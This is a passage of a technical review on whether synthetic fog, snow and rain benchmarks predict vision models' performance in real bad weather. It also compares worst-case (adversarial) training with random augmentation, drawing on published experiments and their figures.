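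Given the results for fog and night, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers don't need to collect real images of such conditions. A high correlation also doesn't show that simulated and real scores are close. If three models score 70%, 60% and 50% in simulated snow and 40%, 30% and 20% in real snow, the correlation is 1. Testing in simulated snow would identify the best model but overstate its real score by 30 points.

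The snow result is surprising because real snow in ACDC includes snow lying on the ground. Sakaridis and colleagues found that road and pavement were hardest to segment in snow, probably because both turn white. Synthetic snow adds flakes to the air but doesn't cover the road or pavement. The high correlation may therefore reflect how well a model handles damaged images in general, rather than snow in particular.

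### The worst of 15 corruptions

Agnihotri and colleagues also took each model's lowest mIoU over the 15 corruptions, which predicted the ACDC results slightly better than the mean did. The two measures correlated very highly with each other, so the small difference is weak evidence for preferring either.

This worst case is much milder than the one an attack finds, because it is the most damaging of only 15 fixed corruptions, and the same one applies to every image. It may not be a weather corruption. If a model scores 55% under snow, 50% under fog and 20% under Gaussian noise, its worst score is 20% no matter how well it handles weather.

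Agnihotri and colleagues tested no optimized attacks. A related benchmark from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), ran pixel attacks on segmentation models. Almost every model failed under L∞ attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, so those results couldn't be used to tell good models from bad. Scores under L2 attacks correlated positively but not strongly with the worst score over the corruptions. Neither study shows whether performance in optimized fog or snow would predict performance in real fog or snow.

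### Does synthetic fog fail because it ignores depth?

Unlike real fog, the fog in ImageNet-C doesn't thicken with distance. This could matter a great deal for street scenes, where distant people and bicycles cover few pixels. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network on each ACDC condition, and the fog network scored 53.5% on people, compared with 67% to 78% for the others. They suggest this is because fog removes contrast from people who are already small in the image.

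Other results in the same comparison suggest that depth isn't the whole explanation. Synthetic frost and snow also ignore depth. The frost is only a photograph laid over the scene, yet it predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Another possible explanation is that synthetic fog at severity 3 affects all the models about equally, which would leave little variation to correlate with anything.

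Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, provide a partial test. They took 40 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and compared their ACDC scores with their scores on several kinds of synthetic images. One kind came from a physics-based fog simulator, probably the one behind Foggy Cityscapes, which applies the scattering formula using depth from Cityscapes' stereo camera. The others came from image generators. For these, Loiseau and colleagues trained an addition to Stable Diffusion that turns a Cityscapes label map into a street scene, then added words such as "in fog" to the prompt. The correlations with ACDC were:

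| Source of synthetic images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based fog simulator | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Generator trained on real bad weather | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The simulator's 0.82 is far above the 0.349 for standard fog, as the depth hypothesis predicts. But the two studies used different models, and scores on clean Cityscapes images predicted scores in real fog about as well as scores on fog from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. At night, by contrast, the synthetic images predicted real scores more than twice as well as clean images did. If clean scores predict real-fog scores equally well for Agnihotri and colleagues' models, they are a better guide to performance in real fog than scores on standard synthetic fog.

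A direct test would evaluate the same models on standard fog and depth-aware fog, then compare both sets of results with those on ACDC. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) already provides depth-aware fog in a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use the scene's geometry. Its fog follows the scattering formula, and its motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones. Agnihotri and colleagues left these corruptions to future work.

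Kar and colleagues checked realism against another simulation, not against photographs. They made 200 images with shallow focus and recreated the same effect in Adobe After Effects, a commercial graphics program. A model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80, but the comparison didn't include fog. Errors also correlated at 0.79 between corruptions made with true depth and those made with depth estimated by MiDaS, the network that *AdvHaze* used, so estimated depth is a reasonable substitute.

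A corruption that uses depth isn't necessarily a useful test. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* ran 61 object detectors on the depth-aware corruptions, and they seemed to fail completely on the fog and on two kinds of motion blur. The paper treats this as a real weakness in the detectors because it considers these corruptions very realistic, but the corruptions could also be too strong at the chosen severity. Detectors that all score near zero can't be ranked, and the benchmark has no real-weather images for detection that could show which explanation is right.

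Depth-aware fog can also be wrong in other ways. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) reports that many simulators rely on depth sensors with limited range, which leaves distant regions completely clear, and that some tint the fog blue or green. Mohamed and Huang's program estimates depth from the image and keeps the fog close to grey, based on over 2,000 photographs of real fog. People preferred its images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons, but this doesn't show that the fog predicts errors better. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving set with three fog densities, recommends checking any result on real measurements.

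### Image classifiers and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 settings and found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness on new, unmodified photographs.

They corrected for the fact that a model with higher accuracy on ordinary images usually does better on every other test too. Their measure, effective robustness, is

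$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test images and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted ones. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that is typical of standard models with the same acc₁. For example, if standard models with 80% on ImageNet usually score 68% on the new images, a model with 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

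The main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs gathered by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet. Effective robustness on it correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions. Results for single perturbations varied widely:

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Worst video frame, set 1 | Worst video frame, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.64 | −0.60 |
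| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| PGD pixel attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The last two columns use real video and count a model's worst prediction within ten frames of a chosen frame, so they measure a natural kind of worst case. Performance under optimized pixel attacks predicted these results far better than performance under fog did. This is probably because models trained on pixel attacks make more consistent predictions across similar frames but improve little against fog.

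On the first video set, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models gave steadier answers but were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than models without that training. Their worst-frame accuracy was high only relative to their low ordinary accuracy.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies used different natural shifts. None of the natural datasets that Taori and colleagues used is a weather set, so their results don't show that synthetic snow fails to predict real snow. ImageNetV2, for example, differs from ImageNet in subtle ways that no corruption program tries to imitate. The tasks also differ. Agnihotri and colleagues' models all learned the same 19 classes from the same street scenes, and ACDC shows similar scenes in worse conditions.

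The size of the correlations probably depends most on whether a study corrects for ordinary accuracy. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy. Across 21 classifiers, the drop on ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.857 with the drop on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 using effective robustness, which corrects for ordinary accuracy. The studies used different models, but the gap is very large for the same natural test set.

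Agnihotri and colleagues correlated uncorrected scores. A partial correlation shows how much clean accuracy could contribute to their result. If s is the synthetic score, r the real score and c the clean score, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of c is

$$\rho_{sr\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{sr}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{rc}^2)}}$$

where each ρ on the right is an ordinary correlation. Suppose clean scores correlate at 0.8 with both other scores. The published 0.759 then shrinks to (0.759 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.33. If they correlate at only 0.5, it stays at 0.68. The paper doesn't report these two correlations in its main analysis, so the added value of the synthetic test could be small or large.

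Clean accuracy doesn't fully explain performance in real weather, though. On ACDC, the Cityscapes-trained HRNet did worse than the older RefineNet (43.7%) and DeepLabv2 (38.0%). Loiseau and colleagues' night results also show that synthetic images can provide information that clean scores don't.

The correction matters less to someone choosing between finished models. If the model that works best in simulated snow also works best in real snow, it doesn't matter whether that model is specially robust or just better overall.

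### Why prediction doesn't show that training helps

Agnihotri and colleagues tested models trained on clear images. The models' scores in synthetic and real weather may rise together because of a shared cause, such as a better backbone. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that models with transformer backbones handled corruptions significantly better than those with convolutional backbones. Training a weak model on synthetic snow doesn't give it a better backbone, and may only teach it to recognize the renderer's flakes, which would raise its score in synthetic snow but not in real snow.

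In Taori and colleagues' data, robustness to brightness changes was among the best predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, close to its baseline's −0.36. A ResNet-50 trained on synthetic fog scored −0.83, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 71.8%. ImageNetV2 isn't a fog test, so these results don't rule out a gain in real fog. But Mohamed and Huang used real fog and found that pre-training on synthetic fog could harm a detector unless they raised the learning rate for the later training on real images.

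## On real bad weather, is worst-case training better than random augmentation?

Nobody seems to have directly compared worst-case training with random augmentation on real bad weather. In the closest experiments, which used simulated weather and real changes in lighting, worst-case training had no consistent advantage under ordinary test conditions, but it was clearly better when the test conditions were also adversarially optimized.

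### When each method should win

Suppose a model trained on random fog labels 94% of images correctly in light fog and 60% in dense fog. A model trained on worst-case fog scores 90% and 75%. If q is the share of foggy images with dense fog, the second model is better overall when

$$15q > 4(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad q>\frac{4}{19}\approx 21\%$$

If only 5% of foggy images show dense fog, the randomly trained model is more accurate, at 92.3% versus 89.3% for the worst-case-trained model. The share of dense fog needed to favor worst-case training drops if errors in dense fog are more dangerous. If each one counts ten times as much as an error in light fog, worst-case training is better once dense fog exceeds 2.6% of cases.

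This example assumes that the attack picks dense fog, which really occurs. It may instead pick fog with a faint pattern tuned to the network, as FogFool does. Training might raise accuracy on that fog from 5% to 70%, but if real fog never looks like this, the gain doesn't help in real weather, and training may still have lowered accuracy in light fog.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe two properties that a simulated perturbation set should have. Let x̃ be a real photograph of scene x in bad weather, g the program that adds weather, and z its settings. The set should contain a close match to the real photograph:

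$$\min_{\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\tilde x\big)\le\eta$$

Here d measures the difference between two images and η is a small tolerance. The second property is that random settings should produce images like x̃ with reasonably high probability. Wong and Kolter connect the first property with adversarial attacks and the second with random augmentation. But the first property is not enough for worst-case training. The set of all possible images satisfies it, because it contains every image of real fog, but the worst case in that set would be a picture of something else. A useful set must also leave out weather that can't happen.

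### Random simulated weather tested on real weather

Random augmentation has the better record on real images. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) reviews several experiments with it. In one, training on Foggy Cityscapes improved segmentation of real foggy scenes. In another, training on rain rendered by a particle simulation, a generative network or a combination of the two notably improved detection and segmentation on real rainy scenes.

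The same review describes a comparison of three ways to add weather to BDD100K driving images. Style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another, produced the best object detectors for real bad weather, ahead of formulas and generative adversarial networks. The choice of renderer therefore matters on real images, even when nobody optimizes its settings.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) compared adverse conditions as training data by adding images of one condition at a time to ACDC's clear images and testing in every real condition. Real images of a condition generally helped most in that same condition, but real snow and rain images helped more in fog than real fog images did. Among generated images, those of night and rain helped most overall, and combining all three generated conditions did not give the best result.

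If training on rain can prepare a model for fog better than training on fog does, adding another kind of weather may matter more than finding the most harmful fog. This is only a guess, because the study did not optimize any weather against the model.

Simulated weather can also resemble the wrong condition. *A-BDD* (2024) trained a classifier to tell real fog, rain, snow and sunshine apart in ACDC images, then applied it to simulated ones. For rain, fog and sun glare, the classifier correctly labelled more than 52% of the images from at least one version of the simulation, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. But it labelled 46% of the images with the lightest version of one rain effect as fog and only about 10% as rain. A worst-case search for rain using such a renderer would optimize images that look more like fog.

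So training on random simulated weather often helps in real weather, although Mohamed and Huang's results show it can also hurt. None of these experiments tested a worst-case version of the same training.

### One weather generator, random and optimized settings

The closest comparison of the two methods comes from Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*. They trained a generative network called MUNIT on two unmatched sets of pictures, such as clear and snowy traffic signs. MUNIT learns to separate the content of a picture from its style, so a new style vector δ puts different snow on the same sign. They then trained classifiers with this generator in three ways:

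- **Random:** Draw three values of δ for each image and train on all three results.
- **Worst of ten:** Draw ten values and train only on the one with the highest loss.
- **Gradient search:** Start from δ = 0, take ten gradient steps that raise the loss, and train on the result.

All three methods also train on the unchanged image. The snow, haze and rain in the test images were artificial too. The differences in the lighting tests were real, because Robey and colleagues sorted ordinary photographs of traffic signs and house numbers by brightness and contrast.

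| Test images | No generator | Random | Worst of ten | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, simulated snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Signs, simulated haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Signs, simulated rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| Signs, real high brightness | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| Signs, real high contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| House numbers, real high brightness | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
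| House numbers, real high contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |

On the three kinds of simulated weather, gradient search raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 74.1%, and random draws raised it to 72.7%. Random draws therefore achieved 92% of gradient search's gain. On the real lighting changes, gradient search scored 14 to 19 points below random draws in three cases and about 16 points above them in the other.

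The poor results of gradient search on house numbers may come from the search itself. The style vector for those images has only two entries, and Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps work badly with so few parameters. Starting every search from the same point also reduces the variety of the training images.

Worst-of-ten training stayed within about 2.5 points of random augmentation in all seven tests. One likely reason is that the published pseudocode selects the worst draws for a whole batch of 64 images rather than for each image. It computes the batch's total loss under ten sets of draws and keeps the set with the highest loss. If the loss on each image independently follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the worst of ten draws for a single image has an average loss of about 2.5. The average over 64 images has a standard deviation of only 1/8, so the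 worst of ten sets has an average loss per image of about 1.2. If the code follows the pseudocode, this training is hardly harsher than random augmentation.

### When the simulated weather doesn't match

Robey and colleagues also tried training with snow that didn't match the test snow. They trained the generator on ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-C's artificial snow, then used that generator to train the traffic-sign classifier. Random draws raised accuracy on the snowy signs from 52.0% to 62.2%, and both worst-case methods raised it to 59.4%. With matching snow, all three had scored over 72%.

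The mismatch therefore reduced performance by 12 to 15 points, while the choice between random and worst-case settings changed it by less than 3. Every renderer differs somewhat from real weather, so this test is more relevant to real driving than those where the generator had learned from the same kind of snow as in the test. Random augmentation also did slightly better here.

Another test asked how well the training carries over to heavier weather. The traffic-sign set has five levels of severity. Robey and colleagues trained the generator on level 2 and compared worst-of-ten training with ordinary training that included labelled level-2 images:

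| Lead of worst-of-ten training | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | 9.8 points |
| Haze | 28.7 points | 25.1 points | 22.6 points |
| Rain | 8.0 points | 7.0 points | 7.9 points |

The lead in heavy snow fits the idea that worst-case training helps in severe conditions. But the lead shrinks with severity for haze and stays about the same for rain. The comparison also doesn't include a version trained on random draws from the same generator, so the generator may account for the whole lead.

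All these sign and house-number classifiers were small networks with two convolutional layers, so their results are weak evidence about the large vision models of 2026. A later account of the same approach, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), reports gains of 20 to 30 points on contrast and brightness over classifiers trained on pixel attacks. Because of that baseline, the gains don't measure the benefit of optimized settings over random ones.

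### Real photographs in different light

Wong and Kolter ran the comparison closest to real weather. Their generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns from pairs of pictures of the same scene and stores the difference between them in a short list of numbers. Random augmentation draws these numbers at random, while worst-case training searches for the worst ones within a set limit.

They trained one generator on a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. They then trained networks to segment these scenes by material and tested them on real photographs of the scenes in other light:

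| Training | Accuracy in real light | Accuracy in optimized light |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting angle | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Random draws from the generator | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case draws from the generator | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Real photographs in many lights | 45.2% | 27.1% |

On real photographs, worst-case training, which optimizes the light, improved accuracy by only 0.2 points over training with randomly drawn light. Training on real photographs in many lights improved it by 3.7 points. When tested under optimized light, worst-case training beat random draws by 10.7 points. But the same generator produced the light for training and testing, so the model had already been trained on this kind of light.

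A similar experiment on CIFAR10 used twelve of the standard corruptions, including simulated weather and blur, at their highest severity:

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Three unseen corruptions | Optimized corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case draws from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

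Again, worst-case training and training on random draws from the generator tied on everything except the optimized test. The paper's text makes the benefit of worst-case training look much larger by comparing 66% with 17.8%, but those figures come from different budgets. At the smaller budget, worst-case training scored 66%, random draws scored 63.3%, and training on the corrupted images scored 37.2%. Optimizing the draws therefore added only about 3 points there.

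Worst-case training did not lower accuracy on clean images in this experiment or in the snow-training tests by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues. The opening example, in which the worst-case model loses four points in light fog, may therefore be too pessimistic, at least when the training uses weather rather than pixel noise. If the loss were one point instead of four, the threshold would fall from 21% to about 6%.

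### Worst-case versions of random augmentation

Several researchers have replaced the random choices in established augmentation methods with a search. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) did this with DeepAugment, which passes training images through an image-to-image network with randomly altered weights. The resulting method, AdA, instead searches for altered weights that make the classifier make mistakes.

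AdA set a new record for mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. It also did substantially better than DeepAugment and AugMix against pixel attacks, but improved only slightly on natural shifts. The CIFAR-10-C result shows that a search can beat random choice on corruptions the search did not use, but it isn't evidence about real fog or snow because the benchmark's weather is simulated.

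AugMax applies the same idea to AugMix by using gradients to find a harmful mixture of image changes. According to *AutoJoin* (2022), AugMix is weak against gradient-based attacks because its random changes are too mild, and AugMax is less efficient because of its search. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) developed AdvMix, which searches for harmful mixtures when training networks to locate people's joints, and tested it on artificially corrupted photographs.

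For driving, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, built weather-like corruptions out of nine simple changes. These are blur, noise, lens distortion, and lighter or darker values in each of six colour channels. The method works in rounds:

1. Make copies of the training images with each change at several fixed strengths.
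2. For each change, find the strength at which the current steering network does worst on validation images.
3. Train on the nine copies this selects, together with the original images.
4. After the last round, fine-tune on the original images alone, and stop if accuracy on the altered ones starts to fall.

Shen and colleagues spaced the strengths by using the Fréchet inception distance to measure how far each copy was from the originals. They put more levels where a small change in this distance affected steering a lot.

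This search applies one strength to every image in the set, which makes it much coarser than a typical attack and, in that respect, closer to natural weather. Shen and colleagues report maximum improvements of 87% on combinations of the nine changes and 77% on corruptions the network had never seen, including snow, frost and fog. The unseen weather was simulated using ImageNet-C corruptions, but the underlying driving images came from four real collections.

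Machiraju and Balasubramanian also report that a steering network became significantly more robust after training on their optimized fog. That gain is over an undefended network, so it doesn't show whether training on optimized fog works better than training on ordinary fog from the same generator.

### Random snow as a defence against optimized snow

Random augmentation can protect against optimized weather too. Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained the motion-estimation network RAFT with random snow in none, half or all of the training frames from one version of Sintel. They did not use any optimized snow in training. The last four columns show how many pixels the network's estimates moved when weather appeared, so lower is better throughout:

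| Snowy frames | Error on Sintel, plain | Error on Sintel, with effects | Wrong pixels on KITTI | Random snow | Optimized snow | Optimized rain | Random fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 3.17 | 5.65% | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 3.54 |
| Half | 1.59 | 3.16 | 5.54% | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 3.52 |
| All | 1.55 | 3.38 | 5.69% | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 3.57 |

Training with random snow in half the frames reduced the effect of optimized snow by 62%, from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels, without lowering accuracy on any of the three ordinary tests. Snow in all the frames made the network slightly more robust but raised the error on the Sintel version with effects by about 7%.

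The protection extended partly to rain, which consists of similar moving particles, but not to fog. The effect of random fog hardly changed, and the effect of optimized fog rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.93 pixels. From training on random snow, the network probably learned to recognize small falling objects rather than to cope with poor visibility.

The figures for optimized snow may be too favourable, because Schmalfuss and colleagues measured them on scenes from Sintel's training set, which the retrained networks had already seen with other snow. On separate test scenes, the effect of random snow fell by 78%, so the protection isn't limited to scenes the networks have seen.

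They point out that random pixel noise doesn't protect networks in this way. FlowFormer trains with random noise, yet pixel attacks still damage it badly. This is probably because optimized noise looks nothing like random noise to a network, whereas an optimized snowflake still looks like a snowflake.

The experiment didn't include training on optimized snow, so it doesn't show whether that would have worked better. It also didn't use real weather. The KITTI test measures ordinary accuracy, and the improvement from 5.65% to 5.54% is small.

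### Pixel training and average-case tests

The 2023 ImageNet-UA results show the opposite strengths of random augmentation and adversarial training most clearly. Kaufmann and colleagues tested six versions of ResNet-50 on the eight main attacks, with and without optimization, and on ImageNet-C:

| Training | Accuracy, unoptimized attacks | Mean corruption error (lower is better) | UA2, optimized attacks |
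|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 76.7 | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 65.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 69.2 | 4.8% |
| L2 pixel attacks | 43.2% | 89.0 | 13.9% |
| L∞ pixel attacks | 40.6% | 85.1 | 10.0% |

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. All three random augmentations improved both average-case scores, and both kinds of adversarial training worsened them.

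The adversarial models in the table were trained on pixel attacks, which lowered their accuracy on clean images, and that drop explains most of their poor average-case results. Training on Wong and Kolter's worst-case corruptions caused no such drop. The table is therefore a good reason not to choose pixel-attack training for ordinary bad weather, but it is only weak, indirect evidence about training on worst-case fog or snow.

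### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would use the same renderer, network and clear, labelled images to compare training with random settings, the worst of several random settings, and fully optimized settings. Each version would get the same total computation, since worst-case training otherwise uses more. All the versions would then be tested on real fog, rain and snow, for which ACDC already provides suitable images of street scenes.

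Such a test needs many images because the differences may be small. Suppose two classifiers disagree about correctness on 10% of the test images, meaning that one is right and the other wrong. With n independent images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images, a real difference of less than about 2 points could easily pass for chance. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 16,000 images. ACDC has about 1,000 labelled images per condition, and many of these come from the same drives. Segmentation gives more information per image than a single label, but neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, which limits the gain. In Wong and Kolter's ordinary tests, random and optimized settings differed by 0.3 points or less, which is too small for a weather test of this size to detect.

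Each version would also need several training runs, because scores vary between runs. Results from Robey and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. Training on the worst of one random draw is the same as training on one random draw, yet the two scored 81.2% and 81.7% on bright house numbers.

### Costs and the worst of a few draws

A forward pass through a network takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step. By this estimate, and leaving out the cost of rendering, the three methods of Robey and colleagues compare as follows:

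| Training | Passes per image | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Three random draws | 4 training steps | 4 |
| Worst of ten draws | 10 forward passes, 2 training steps | About 5 |
| Ten gradient steps | 10 attack steps, 2 training steps | About 12 |

Random augmentation takes no more compute than ordinary training when one randomly altered copy replaces each clear image. Gradient search through a complicated renderer takes far more. Schmalfuss and colleagues write that optimizing snow for the Sintel test set alone may take several days on an A100 graphics processor. Adversarial training would have to repeat such a search many times for every training image.

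Training on the worst of k random draws lies between the two extremes:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\Big[\max_{i\le k} L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta_i)),y\big)\Big]$$

With k = 1 this is random augmentation, and as k grows it approaches worst-case training over the weather the program can draw. If a share p of all settings causes an error, the probability that at least one of k draws causes an error is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 10% and k = 10, that is 65%, compared with 10% for a single draw. For p = 0.1% and the same k, it is only 1%.

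The method therefore concentrates on fairly common failures and almost excludes those that need a very unusual setting, which makes it better suited to natural weather than gradient search. The sampled settings still have to resemble real weather, because a failure that is common in the renderer may be rare outdoors.

Robey and colleagues varied k on the house-number images with real differences in brightness:

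| k | Train on all k random draws | Train on the worst of k | k gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 82.5% | 76.3% |

Choosing the worst of 20 draws raised accuracy by 2 points over a single draw. Using more random draws per image lowered it by up to 2 points, so adding more random weather is not a good use of extra computation. Taking more than one gradient step also lowered accuracy. The accuracies in this table are much higher than those for what appears to be the same brightness test in the main comparison, where worst-of-ten training scored 70.9% and gradient search 52.2%. The setups must have differed, so the trends within this table are more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

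Worst-of-ten training had a larger advantage in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on rotations and shifts, possibly because they chose the worst draw for each image.

Worst-of-k training also needs no gradients from the renderer. *AutoJoin* criticizes MaxUp, a method of this type, for requiring extra forward passes, but the rendering can be done in advance. A developer could use a slow, realistic program to make 20 foggy versions of each photograph, store them, and train on whichever version gives the highest loss. Shen and colleagues' method similarly prepares copies at fixed strengths before training starts.
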